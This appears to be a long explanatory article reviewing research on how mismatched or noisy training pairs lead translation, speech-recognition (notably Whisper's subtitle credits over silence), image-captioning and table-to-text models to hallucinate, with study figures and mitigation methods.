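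The percentages are rough. With only 21 probes, each sentence changes a rate by almost five percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval around the 42.9% runs from about 24% to 63%. Even the clean model's rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%. The paper reports no measure of agreement between raters. When the researchers trained models from English to German instead, the hallucination rate was 14.3% with all-different pairs and 9.5% with shared targets, which reversed their earlier order. Shared sources again caused the most loops, at 47.6%, and both hallucinations with shared targets were exact copies. The link between how the pairs were arranged and the type of fault therefore looks more reliable than any of the rates.

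*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) examined a translation model trained on about two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million pairs, with no added noise. Professional translators checked 3,415 of its outputs, most of them flagged as suspicious by automatic methods, and found 294 hallucinations. Of 44 distinct outputs with no connection to the source, only four were exact copies of a training target, but many others contained long stretches of text that were frequent in the training data. For a sentence about opening the windows of a room and admiring the view, the model wrote "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Copying a whole sentence seems to be the extreme case, which Raunak and colleagues produced by repeating each target 1,000 times.

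### Hallucination without added noise

In a separate experiment, Raunak and colleagues trained ten models without adding any bad pairs, each on a random selection of about 101,000 of the 160,000 pairs. They measured how much better a model reproduced a pair's target if that pair had been in its training set. A large difference means the models had memorised the pair. They then took the 100 most memorised pairs and 100 random others, put a common word in front of each German sentence, and looked for translations that no longer resembled those produced without the added word.

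This happened to 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the random ones. The gap varied with the measure of memorisation. It was 42 to 2 with BLEU, but only 8 to 4 when the measure required an exact match with the target. The most memorised pairs included "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" and lines of arithmetic. These are odd but mostly valid translations, so filtering out mismatched pairs would not remove this fault.

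The supposedly clean talks also contained mismatched pairs. One German sentence meaning "and we had no idea where he was" was paired with the English "it looks like the technological problem is solved". The pair's memorisation score was 0.08, on a scale where 1 means full memorisation, so the model had barely memorised this one-off mismatch.

### When a noisy model writes the next model's data

Developers often use one translation model to make training data for another. In knowledge distillation, a "teacher" model translates the training sources, and a "student" learns from those translations instead of the original targets. In back-translation, a model translates real target-language text into the source language, and the new model trains on these machine-made sources paired with the real targets. In both cases, when the first model hallucinates, the second trains on a mismatched pair.

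Raunak and colleagues wrote an automatic detector to count such pairs. It first selects the 1% of translations least similar in meaning to their source, as measured by sentence vectors. It then flags those that repeat a phrase too often or appear as the translation of several different sources.

For distillation, Raunak and colleagues had each German–English model translate the original 160,000 talk sentences. The detector flagged 41 pairs in the original data, 120 after translation by the clean teacher, 688 after translation by the teacher with shared targets, and between 119 and 136 for each of the other three noisy teachers. As the researchers say, all the noisy models amplified hallucination compared with the original data. The clean teacher did too, and only the teacher with shared targets amplified it much more than the clean one.

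For back-translation, English–German models translated a million English sentences from WMT. The detector flagged 7,280 translations when the mismatched pairs added to training shared a target, 5,009 when the pairs were all different, 12 when a fixed set of pairs was repeated, and 3 when the pairs shared a source. There was no clean model for comparison, but the counts of 12 and 3 suggest that the background level is low. All-different pairs had made no difference in distillation, where the source sentences came from talks, but they did here, where the source sentences resembled those in the mismatched pairs. This again fits a mismatch rate that depends on the input.

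The back-translation figures are probably too low. The detector checks only the least similar 1% of translations, so it can flag at most 10,000 in a million. Before that restriction, it found 176,184 translations in the shared-targets set that the model had given for more than one English sentence, compared with 65 for fixed pairs. A model trained on this data would be given the same German sentence with many different English targets, the shared-sources arrangement that caused the loops.

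The detector also makes errors. When Guerreiro and colleagues applied its rule about repeated translations to their own model, the rule flagged 47 of the outputs that the translators had checked, of which 18 were correct, 19 had lesser errors and 10 were hallucinations. The rule about repeated phrases flagged nothing wrongly but found only 32 of 86 looping outputs. So the difference between 120 and 136 means little, though the one between 120 and 688 is harder to dismiss.

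Raunak and colleagues did not train any student models, but Dankers and Raunak (2025) later did in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, using 12 to 48 million pairs per language direction and no added noise. On average, the students produced 31% more looping output than models of the same size trained on the original data, although the increase varied widely between languages.

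### Which kinds of noise hurt translation most

Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, had already compared a wider range of faults. They began by reading 200 German–English pairs from a raw version of ParaCrawl, a web collection. Only 23% were acceptable. In 41% the sentences were not translations of each other, in 20% both sides were in the same language, and in another 4% the target was simply a copy of the source. (The volunteers in the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues rated ParaCrawl far higher, but the project filters its official releases.)

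They then imitated these faults one at a time by adding bad pairs to a clean training set, in amounts from 5% to 100% of its size. The model trained only on the clean set scored 27.2 BLEU.

| Noise added to the clean data | BLEU at 5% | BLEU at 20% | BLEU at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target is an untranslated copy of the German | 17.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Raw web crawl | 27.4 | 24.7 | 17.3 |
| Target is in French | 26.7 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
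| Unrelated English target | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| Source words in random order | 26.9 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| Target words in random order | 27.0 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| Source is in French | 26.9 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| Source is an untranslated copy of the English | 27.2 | 26.7 | 26.9 |

Untranslated targets did far more harm than any other kind of mismatch. At 20%, the model copied 60% of the German test sentences word for word. Unrelated targets lowered the score by less than two points, even when they made up half of the training pairs.

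This is probably the effect that Yoshida and colleagues described, in which one bad text becomes more likely than any of the many good ones. If the number of copies added is 5% of the number of clean pairs, a model that matches the proportions gives a probability of close to 5% to copying the source sentence exactly. The best single English translation of a long sentence may get less. Unrelated targets are all different, so their probability is not concentrated on one output.

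Models trained with untranslated targets scored higher at first, then lower as they fitted the copies. Khayrallah and Koehn also trained an older statistical translator, which builds sentences from a table of short phrases. It hardly ever copied a sentence, and the raw web crawl raised its score by 1.2 BLEU but lowered the neural model's by 9.9.

These results are only indirect evidence about hallucination. A German sentence returned in German is useless as a translation, but it contains nothing that the source does not support. The pairs with unrelated targets are the true mismatches here, and their effect might not have shown up in BLEU scores, as happened for Raunak and colleagues.

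The type of input also mattered when the added pairs had French targets. With the most French pairs added, half of all the German training sentences had French translations, but only 6.7% of the test output was in French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to the French pairs coming from a different kind of text, so the test sentences looked more like the clean data.

### Speech and images

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, repeated the four arrangements with a small speech recogniser. They added 10,000 mismatched recordings to 104,000 good ones from audiobooks and averaged the word error rate over four test sets.

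| Bad pairs added | Average WER |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| Shared sources | 12.2% |
| All different | 13.9% |
| Fixed pairs | 15.4% |
| Shared targets | 27.4% |

With shared targets, about 8% of the test transcripts were hallucinations, compared with 1–2% for the other noisy models, and most of the errors were copies of the repeated training transcripts. This matches the translation result. The hallucination rate is higher than we might expect, because the correct transcript should still have had about a 91% chance. But uncertainty about each word lowers the probability of the whole transcript. If a recogniser gives each correct word of a 30-word sentence a probability of 85%, it gives the whole correct transcript less than 1%, and a memorised line may well be more probable.

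Looping came mainly from fixed pairs, whereas in translation it came from shared sources. The model trained on all-different pairs showed its fault most clearly when Frieske and Shi added a burst of random noise to the start of each recording. It then hallucinated more, and most of the hallucinations were new sentences rather than copies. Frieske and Shi identified hallucinations with an automatic rule and chose its thresholds by looking at the errors, so the counts depend partly on those thresholds.

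In *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning*, Kang, Mun and colleagues (2022) trained captioning models on CC3M, a collection of about three million web images with alt text. They replaced a growing share of the captions with captions from random other images, trained every model for the same number of steps, and tested the models on MSCOCO photographs. An ordinary captioner got much worse as the share of swapped captions rose. Discarding pairs with low CLIP similarity (a score for how well a text matches an image) reduced the decline, and a captioner that received a label for each pair's quality declined least.

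Their curve measures how closely the output resembles human captions, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from naming things that were not in the picture. Swapping captions also removes a good pair for every bad one it creates, so some of the loss could come from having fewer good pairs to learn from. Raunak and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving all the good pairs in place.

### Do larger models behave the same way?

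No published study seems to have run the four arrangements on a model with billions of parameters and counted the hallucinations. The closest test in translation is *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which fine-tuned three language models on English–French pairs after replacing up to 40% of the French sentences with unrelated ones. At 40%, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) fell from 52.0 to 50.4 BLEU, and Qwen2 (half a billion) fell from 44.8 to 42.7. GPT-2, the smallest, could barely translate even without the noise and fell from 5.1 to 1.8. The two larger models look robust, but the experiment tested only scattered noise, which should do the least damage to the most likely output, and it measured the damage with BLEU, which doesn't count hallucinations.

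A large model may need very little data to pick up a translation habit, good or bad. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports strong translation after fine-tuning on as few as 32 sentence pairs. Noisy machine-made targets caused more problems in languages the model had seen often in earlier training than in less familiar ones.

The evidence for images is more direct. In *Corrupted but Not Broken*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) took an image model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers, after replacing some of the answers with wrong ones written by GPT-4o. With half the answers wrong, the model's score on POPE, the yes-or-no test for objects in a picture, fell from 84.3 to 62.9, and its average over 11 tests from 61.7 to 49.1.

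Nearly all the damage came from the wrong answers themselves, not from having fewer correct examples. With 60% of the answers wrong, the model averaged 39.1, while a model trained on only 40,000 correct examples, with no wrong ones, scored 59.3. However, the wrong answers were written to contradict the picture, such as "yes" where the correct answer was "no". A model may learn from them to give answers that contradict the picture, which random alt text would not teach it.

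Much of the damage was reversible. Gou and colleagues looked for weights that mattered for the wrong answers but not for the right ones. Switching off those weights, 1.4% of the model's total, brought the average back up to 57.1. When they corrupted the training data for all but one type of task, the model did about as well on that task as one trained only on clean data.

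## Why does Whisper write subtitle credits over silence?

Whisper seems to have the same fault as the small models that Raunak and colleagues trained with shared targets. It transcribes most speech well, but over silence or music it often writes a whole sentence that probably recurs in its training data, such as a subtitle credit or a line thanking people for watching. Unlike those small models, Whisper is in everyday use, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that people download its large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month.

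Nobody outside OpenAI can check directly whether mismatched pairs are the cause. The company released the models and the code that runs them but not the training data, so outsiders cannot count how many silent segments had a credit as their transcript. They infer the link from OpenAI's description of the data, the phrases Whisper writes and tests of the finished models.

### How OpenAI built the data

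Radford and colleagues collected 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. About 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English text. They removed bad pairs in several passes:

- Rules caught transcripts that looked like the output of other speech recognisers, such as text all in capitals or text without a single comma.
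- One program identified the language of the speech and another the language of the transcript. If the two differed, the pair was out, unless the transcript was in English, in which case it became a translation example.
- A further check removed near-duplicate transcripts.
- After training a first model, the researchers calculated its error rate on each source of data and looked by hand at large sources with high error rates, so that they could remove the worst.

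The inspection revealed many transcripts that covered only part of the speech or were misaligned with it, as well as machine-made captions that the rules had missed.

A translator's credit could pass nearly all of these checks. A person wrote it, with ordinary capitals and punctuation. Two films with the same translator's credit have otherwise different subtitles, so they would not look like duplicates. A few extra words at the end of a two-hour film barely change its error rate. The language check should have stopped some credits, because "translation by" in Arabic suggests a film in another language with Arabic subtitles. If the credits came from such films, either the check missed some of them or the films also had an Arabic soundtrack.

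Radford and colleagues then cut the audio into 30-second windows. They kept windows without speech at a reduced rate and used them to teach the model to output a special no-speech token. Their description of the method gives neither the rate nor the test for whether a window contained speech. If they judged by the transcript, they dropped some of the silent windows with blank transcripts but kept the silent windows with subtitle credits as transcripts, as in the example of the thousand silent segments.

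Whisper uses its no-speech token to filter out text written over silence. Radford and colleagues found that the token's probability alone was not a reliable sign of silence, so they added a second condition. The filter discards a window's text only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text's tokens is below −1, which indicates low confidence in the text. This works badly for memorised text. If a credit has eight tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 5% and each of the others 95%, the average log-probability is −0.42, so the filter keeps the credit however high the no-speech probability is.

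Most published tests use large-v3, which had different training data. Hugging Face's *Whisper* model card, which includes text from OpenAI's card, lists 1 million hours of web audio with noisy transcripts and 4 million hours transcribed by the previous version, large-v2. Any credits that large-v2 wrote over silence would have become training targets unless OpenAI removed them. Any such targets do not seem to have made the fault worse in every respect, since Zolkepli found that large-v2 wrote words for 85.7% of clips of an empty room and large-v3 for 61.9%.

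### The phrases

Users have reported similar lines in many languages. Healy quotes an Arabic one, "Translation by Nancy Qunqar", which a user got every time the audio was completely silent, and a German one that credits the broadcaster ZDF "for funk, 2017", funk being a German public-service youth network. A Romanian transcript ended with a reminder to like and subscribe. *Subtitles created by amara.org, QTSS etc*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists a Welsh line thanking people for watching, and Italian and French credits to Amara.org, a site where volunteers subtitle videos. In *Whisper API hallucinating on empty sections*, on the same forum, uanandaraja reports "thanks for watching" and "sub by x" in the empty stretches at the start or end of Indonesian recordings. Zolkepli adds the Russian for "to be continued".

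The credits are the best evidence that Whisper's training data included subtitle files. People hardly ever say a subtitle credit aloud, so a model trained only on accurate transcripts would have almost no chance to learn one. Credits also tend to come at the end of a video, over silence or music. And a model would not produce a credit naming a particular broadcaster, youth network and year from a general knowledge of German. "Like and subscribe" is weaker evidence, because presenters do say it and it could come from an accurate transcript. A plain "thank you" is weaker still. *MOSEL* (2024), which presents a collection of speech in European languages, reports that it was the whole transcript of many Czech and Lithuanian segments.

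Whisper also adds these phrases to transcripts of recordings that have nothing to do with online video. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast in Amharic. Whisper's first large version ended the transcript with lines such as "I hope you enjoyed this video", often repeating one for several minutes, and large-v3 did much the same. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), 4 of 16 transcribed conversations contained invented sentences, and one of them ended with "Subtitles by" and a name.

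Web addresses in Whisper's output also hint that it memorised text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Whisper added "For more information, visit www.FEMA.gov" to a story about a boy kicking a ball through a window. FEMA is the US disaster agency. The user who posted *Weird whisper transcription links to FEMA.gov* had also found links to its site in transcripts of voice messages. Whisper is unlikely to have added the same address to two unrelated sets of recordings by chance. Koenecke and colleagues also found "SnowBibbleDog.com", which looks invented, so Whisper may have learned the format of such lines as well as some particular ones.

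In one long transcript from the forum, an Italian credit fills 288 consecutive entries. The entries the user posted are exactly 30 seconds apart, the length of Whisper's window, so the model seems to have written the credit again in each window. Whisper can also use the previous window's transcript as context, and then one credit makes the next more likely.

### How often it happens

Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 1,810 clips without speech: 42 of room tone (the faint background sound of an empty room), 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds that human labellers had marked as free of voices. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the room-tone clips, 97.0% of the music clips and 89.9% of the rest. With only 42 room-tone clips, each one changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points. Some of the music may include singing.

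Other published rates range from about 1% to almost 100%. Barański and colleagues (2025) ran large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports text for nearly every clip in UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises such as drills and air conditioners. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports a lower rate on the same clips.

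| Test | Audio | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | 8,732 clips of city noise | Any text | 99.97% |
| Zolkepli | 600 clips of music | Any words | 97.0% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | The 8,732 clips of city noise | Text left after the no-speech filter | 76.1% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | Any words | 61.9% |
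| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 recordings without speech | Any text | 40.3% |
| Koenecke and colleagues | 13,140 short segments of speech | Invented phrases | 1.4% |

The last row is for OpenAI's online service in 2023, and the others are for large-v3.

Much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. On 38% of the room-tone clips, large-v3 wrote only punctuation, which is an error but will not mislead a reader. The no-speech filter probably accounts for most of the gap between the two rates for city noise. Recording length also affects the rate, as Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala note in describing Barański and colleagues' results.

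The way people cut recordings matters even more. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which large-v3 either wrote words where a speech detector found none or repeated a token at least six times. Such clips made up 54.70% of AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips with all sorts of sounds, but only 0.41% of GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the speech. In a carefully selected set of read speech, the rate was 0.01%. A developer who tests Whisper only on standard speech collections will rarely see the fault.

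### Invented sentences in real conversations

Koenecke and colleagues studied recordings of people speaking, some with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and others with no speech impairment. The speakers answered interview questions, described pictures and retold stories such as Cinderella. The researchers cut the recordings into segments of about a sentence and ran each one through OpenAI's service in April 2023 and again in May. They then checked by hand the transcripts that were longer than the actual speech and differed by several words between the two runs.

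Koenecke and colleagues give the hallucination rate as both 1.4% and "roughly 1%". Whisper invented a phrase in at least one of two runs for 187 of the 13,140 segments, or 1.4%. Over both runs, 312 of the 26,280 transcripts contained an invented phrase, or 1.2%. The researchers judged 38% of the 312 to be harmful, which is about one in every 220 of all transcripts. By their count, 19% of the 312 involved violence, sexual content or stereotypes, 13% made up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated a broadcaster or YouTuber, thanked viewers or linked to a website. Some transcripts fell into more than one group.

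Only the 8% group resembles subtitle boilerplate, so mismatched credits seem to explain only a small part of what Whisper invents during speech. Most of the other examples continue the speaker's story. After "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added instructions for mixing softened butter in one run and for dipping sticks in egg wash in the other. But the method would have missed much of the boilerplate, because it detected only text that changed between runs, and a memorised credit is likely to come out the same both times.

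Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. When the researchers compared people of similar age, education and other characteristics, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. The researchers suggest that pauses cause the gap, but pauses seem to explain only part of it. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for other speakers. In the researchers' regression, that 26-percentage-point difference raises the odds of an invention by about 28%. Having aphasia raises the odds by another 44% after allowing for pauses and the number of words, though the evidence for this second effect is weaker. Segments with more words also had more inventions, which silence cannot explain.

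When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments through Whisper in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations, probably because OpenAI had updated the service. Speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies had no comparable failures on the same segments. That comparison favours the competitors, because the segments were chosen for Whisper's mistakes. A fair test would check every service for mistakes on all 13,140 segments.

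Such errors could easily do damage in medical notes. Koenecke and colleagues warn that an automated patient record could list drugs that nobody prescribed, and the model card advises against using Whisper for high-risk decisions. Clinicians use at least one tool built on Whisper, according to an Associated Press count cited in Dograh's *Why Whisper Hallucinates on Silence and How to Fix It*. Most of Koenecke and colleagues' recordings came from university hospitals, but they were research interviews, so the 1.4% figure is a poor guide to the rate in consultations.

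### Could something other than the data explain it?

In the model card, OpenAI suggests that invented text comes from both noisy training data and the language prior, which leads Whisper to mix predicting the next word with transcribing the sound. The prior alone would explain fluent text where the audio gives no guidance, and some of the inventions during speech. In one of the Swiss German conversations, a woman described her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much", which continues the theme but contradicts the facts.

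The prior cannot be the whole explanation, because the sound affects what Whisper writes. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala cite "dog, dog, dog, dog" over barking and "the train is coming up" over a car horn. Barański and colleagues also found applause markers and imitations of animal noises. Subtitles for deaf viewers often describe sounds, so some of these outputs may come from well-matched pairs. Tests that count any text as a hallucination still count these outputs as errors.

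The prior is learned from the same training pairs as the rest of the model, so a specific credit still needs a source in the data. But Whisper often outputs text other than credits. Of the transcripts that Wang and colleagues got for city noise, 55.2% were the single word "so", and only 8.5% were longer than five tokens. This is a guess, but "so" may also come from mismatched pairs, since people often start talking with it after a pause, and a slightly mistimed transcript would pair the word with the pause.

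*Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) mentions another hypothesis, that Whisper's training data had too few silent examples with blank transcripts. For this reason, the researchers added 100 hours of audio without speech to their own training data. This hypothesis fits with the one about credits, since a shortage of blank transcripts would have the same effect as an excess of credits.

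The silence Whisper adds to short recordings might contribute to the credits, but it doesn't seem to be enough to cause them by itself. Whisper pads any shorter recording to 30 seconds, so a four-second clip gets 26 seconds of silence after it. If that silence were enough, short clips of speech would produce credits constantly. Zolkepli had text-to-speech programs read out Whisper's usual stock phrases and tested the model on 6,267 of these clips, with and without two seconds of room tone on each side. The model recovered 69.8% of the phrases without the room tone and 68.5% with it, so adding a little background sound around speech made almost no difference.

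Beam search is an unlikely cause, because Zolkepli used greedy decoding throughout and still got words on nearly all the music clips. Radford and colleagues adopted beam search partly because it looped less often than greedy decoding, and a beam of five lowered the average word error rate on long recordings from 11.0% to 10.6%. A wider beam might still favour memorised sentences, as it favoured copies in Ott and colleagues' translator.

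The architecture probably matters more. Some speech recognisers use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which assigns a letter (or a piece of a word) or a blank to every short frame of audio, then merges repeats and deletes the blanks. The probability of a text is the sum over all the frame-by-frame sequences a that reduce to it:

P(y | x) = Σ P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x) × … × P(a_T | x)

A CTC model's prediction for each frame depends on the audio but not on the words already written, so, unlike in Whisper, the first few words of a credit can't make the rest more likely. The model can also represent silence easily, by outputting a blank in every frame. Wang and colleagues tested a CTC model on the city noises, and it wrote text for 13.52% of them, compared with 99.97% for Whisper.

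The two models also had different training data, so the gap does not measure the effect of architecture alone. For a cleaner comparison, Radford and colleagues suggested, as future work, training a CTC model without Whisper's decoder (the part that writes the text) to see how much of Whisper's behaviour remained. Testing the effect of the data would require removing the credits, retraining the same model and counting what it writes over silence. OpenAI could do this with Whisper, and the open data that Ngo and colleagues collected would allow a similar experiment.

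### Where in the network the fault sits

Wang and colleagues searched Whisper's decoder for the parts that produce text over noise. Each decoder layer has 20 attention heads, units that determine which earlier positions to draw information from. They switched off one head number at a time, then combinations.

| Change to large-v3 | Text on city noise | WER on clear read speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% |
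| Heads 1 and 6 off | 50.16% | 5.70% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 off | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 off | 28.91% | 15.87% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 fine-tuned on noise | 15.51% | 2.19% |
| Whole decoder fine-tuned on noise | 0.01% | 100% |

For the last two rows, they trained the model further on 105 hours of noise and music with blank transcripts. Training only the three heads removed most of the text over noise and hardly affected speech. Training the whole decoder the same way ruined the model. A model that writes nothing has a word error rate of 100%.

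Wang and colleagues conclude that three heads cause over 75% of the hallucinations. This is less precise than it sounds, because each head number covers one head in every decoder layer. With 32 layers, "three heads" means 96 out of 640. The numbering within a layer is also arbitrary, so head 1 in one layer need not have anything in common with head 1 in the next. The researchers describe 12 of the 20 head numbers as robust because hallucination rose when they switched those heads off. But the rate was already 99.97%, so it could rise by at most three clips.

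Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala looked for directions in the decoder's internal state instead. They collected the state (a long list of numbers) at one layer for noise clips that made Whisper write text and for noise clips that left it silent. They subtracted the second group from the first, pair by pair, and extracted the few directions along which the two groups differed most. If the rows of a matrix B are these directions, they change each state h like this:

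h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

With α = 1, this removes everything in the state that lies along those directions. In large-v3, four directions at layer 28 worked best. Changing early layers had little effect.

For city noise, the change reduced the share of clips with text from 76.1% to 0.9%, but it made the filter reject 10.5% of clear speech, up from almost none. A milder version applies the change only when the unaltered model gives a no-speech probability of at least 5%. It left text on 2.7% of the noise clips and rejected 2.9% of the speech, and the word error rate rose from 4.1% to 6.2%.

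The change works mainly by raising the no-speech probability, which suggests that the decoder often has some information that nobody is speaking but gives it too little weight. With the standard filter, the small and medium models wrote text on 12.3% and 14.5% of the city noises, compared with 76.1% for large-v3. The difference could come from model size or from the pseudo-labels in large-v3's training data. The ranking may also depend on the kind of noise. On another sound collection, the paper reports the same rate for small and large-v3, 21.35%, though this may be a copying error.

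Both studies show that adjusting the decoder can suppress most of the text, but they changed nothing else, so they don't rule out a role for the rest of the network. Their results also differ from those of Zolkepli's later fine-tuning experiments on which decoder components matter most. Neither study can show what caused the fault, because a habit learned from mismatched pairs would be stored in the network's weights like any other.

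### Fixes outside the model

The usual fix is to run a speech detector first and give Whisper only the parts with speech. In a test by Barański and colleagues, this cut Whisper's word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%. Adding a blocklist, which deletes known stock phrases from the transcript, reduced it to 6.5%.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared such fixes with their own method, averaging results over three collections of noise. Whisper large-v3 with only the standard filter wrote text for 47.2% of clips. A blocklist reduced this to 44.1%, a speech detector to 5.2%, and the milder version of their method to 4.1%. On clear speech, the detector rejected nothing and lowered the word error rate from plain Whisper's 4.1% to 2.7%. Developers who can run a detector therefore have little reason to alter the decoder.

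Speech detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a result in which Silero, a widely used detector, correctly classified only 61% of the clips in one collection of environmental sounds. Any sound a detector mistakes for speech still goes to Whisper.

A blocklist can only remove phrases that somebody has already seen. Zolkepli combined public lists, most of them made from Whisper's output, into a list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. Of the 39,476 considered for further use, 35,594 had occurred only once, so Whisper repeats some phrases often but also produces many rare ones. On clips where a detector had found no speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list. Zolkepli had chosen these clips because Whisper failed on them, so the share may be different for ordinary silence.

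Blocklists can also delete real speech, since people say "thank you" and presenters say "thanks for watching". On clips with speech, between 18% and 22% of outputs matched the list. A blocklist is therefore much safer when a detector has already found no speech.

Developers can also make Whisper's own filter stricter. For the medium model, lowering the no-speech threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 cut the share of noise clips that produced text from 29.5% to 13.1%, while rejecting 0.8% of speech. Large-v3 benefited much less, with its rate falling only from 47.2% to 46.0% at a threshold of 0.5. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, lacks both the no-speech and average log-probability thresholds, so anyone who runs Whisper on it has to supply their own detector.

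## Does the same fault appear in captioning, summarisation and medical reports?

Models for captioning, summarisation and medical reports all write things that their inputs do not support. The mismatched text in their training data rarely looks like a subtitle credit and is usually on topic, well written and true. The writer knew things that the input does not show and included them because readers would want to know them. In several widely used datasets, most of the target texts contain information that is missing from their inputs.

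### Alt text that names people, places and dates

A caption usually appears beside its picture, so its writer has little reason to describe what readers can already see. *Conceptual Captions* (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a concert photograph whose alt text names the singer Justin Timberlake, the festival, the exact date and the town in Tennessee. A fan might recognise the singer, but nobody could tell the date from the photograph.

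A captioner trained on alt text that still contained names described a photograph of the Australian singer Jimmy Barnes performing in Sydney as "Singer Justin Bieber performs onstage during the Billboard Music Awards at the MGM". One example can't show how often this happens, but we would expect this kind of guess from a model that can recognise a singer on a stage and has learned that captions name the singer and the event.

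Sharma and colleagues chose to keep such pairs and make the text more general. A program looked up each name in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, and replaced it with a word for its type, so that "Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart" became "actors". It also deleted dates, many locations and most numbers. The Timberlake caption became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". Finally, the program dropped any caption that mentioned a type of thing that appeared 100 times or fewer in the collection. Together with earlier filters on the images and text, this left 3.3 million pairs from more than 5 billion images.

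Three raters judged each of 4,000 of these captions, and a majority called 90.3% of them good. But the raters used common sense, which is more forgiving than checking whether the picture supports every word. A photograph of a man at a microphone may not show that he is a pop artist or that he is at a festival. Replacing a name with a general term mainly makes a guess more likely to be right, because "pop artist" is true of far more singers than "Justin Bieber" is. *Conceptual 12M* (2021), a later collection, relaxed the filters to keep more pairs, and some developers have replaced alt text altogether with machine-written captions.

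### Invented objects after training on clean captions

Image captioning models also name objects that are not in the picture, even when their training data contains no alt text. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues tested models trained on MSCOCO, whose captions people wrote specifically to describe the pictures. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the models' captions named an absent object.

Most of these objects would have been plausible in the scene. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of them, depending on the model. The most common object was a dining table, which often followed the words "sitting" or "top". On average, the invented object was the sixth word of a nine-word caption. When Rohrbach and colleagues blocked one captioner from naming absent objects, the words after the blocked one changed 47.3% of the time. One invented object can also lead to another, as when a captioner names an absent dog and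 then an absent frisbee.

They then removed or replaced parts of one captioner while keeping its training captions the same. The complete model named an absent object in 10.8% of its captions. Removing the mechanism that lets it focus on particular parts of the picture raised the rate to 14.2%, and also replacing its part-by-part image features with a single summary of the whole picture raised it to 25.7%. Versions that hallucinated more also made errors closer to the predictions of a model that sees only the earlier words. Since the training captions never changed, the increase must come from how much information the model could get from the image.

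The training objective also affected how often captioners invented objects. Many developers trained captioners further to raise their CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human captions. For one model, this increased the share of captions mentioning an object that wasn't in the image from 8.4% to 13.6%. CIDEr barely penalises one wrong object in an otherwise good caption, so a model can improve its score while inventing more objects.

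Sharma and colleagues compared captioners trained on MSCOCO with the same designs trained on their cleaned alt text. On photographs from Flickr, a majority of raters approved 50.6% of the captions from their best alt-text model and 36.2% from the same design trained on MSCOCO. In their examples, the MSCOCO models added a birthday cake and a clock that weren't in the photographs. They write that the alt-text models did not seem to have this problem, though one of them did put the child in the cake example "at a birthday party". They suggest that the cause is repetition in MSCOCO, where pictures of a child at a table usually include a cake. But their alt-text collection was also far larger and more varied than MSCOCO, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

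### Biographies from tables

WikiBio, a dataset for training models to write a sentence from a table, pairs the fact table in a Wikipedia biography with the opening of the article. The writers of these articles were not limited to the table. For example, Michael Dahlquist's table gives his dates of birth and death, birthplace and occupation as a drummer, while the text adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm.

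In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019), Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues had three workers check each of 1,100 such texts against its table. By majority vote, 62% contained extra information. That figure is approximate because the workers often disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer from a table. Their agreement score was 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

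In the same study, workers chose between pairs of sentences about the same table, with instructions to count any extra information against a sentence, even if it was true. They preferred sentences from the best type of model to the Wikipedia sentences it had trained on. A model can therefore end up better grounded than its training data. This fits with what we know about scattered errors, since almost every musician played in a different band and no single band name is likely to become the most probable next word. However, the workers also judged how natural and informative the sentences were, so their preference doesn't measure hallucination alone.

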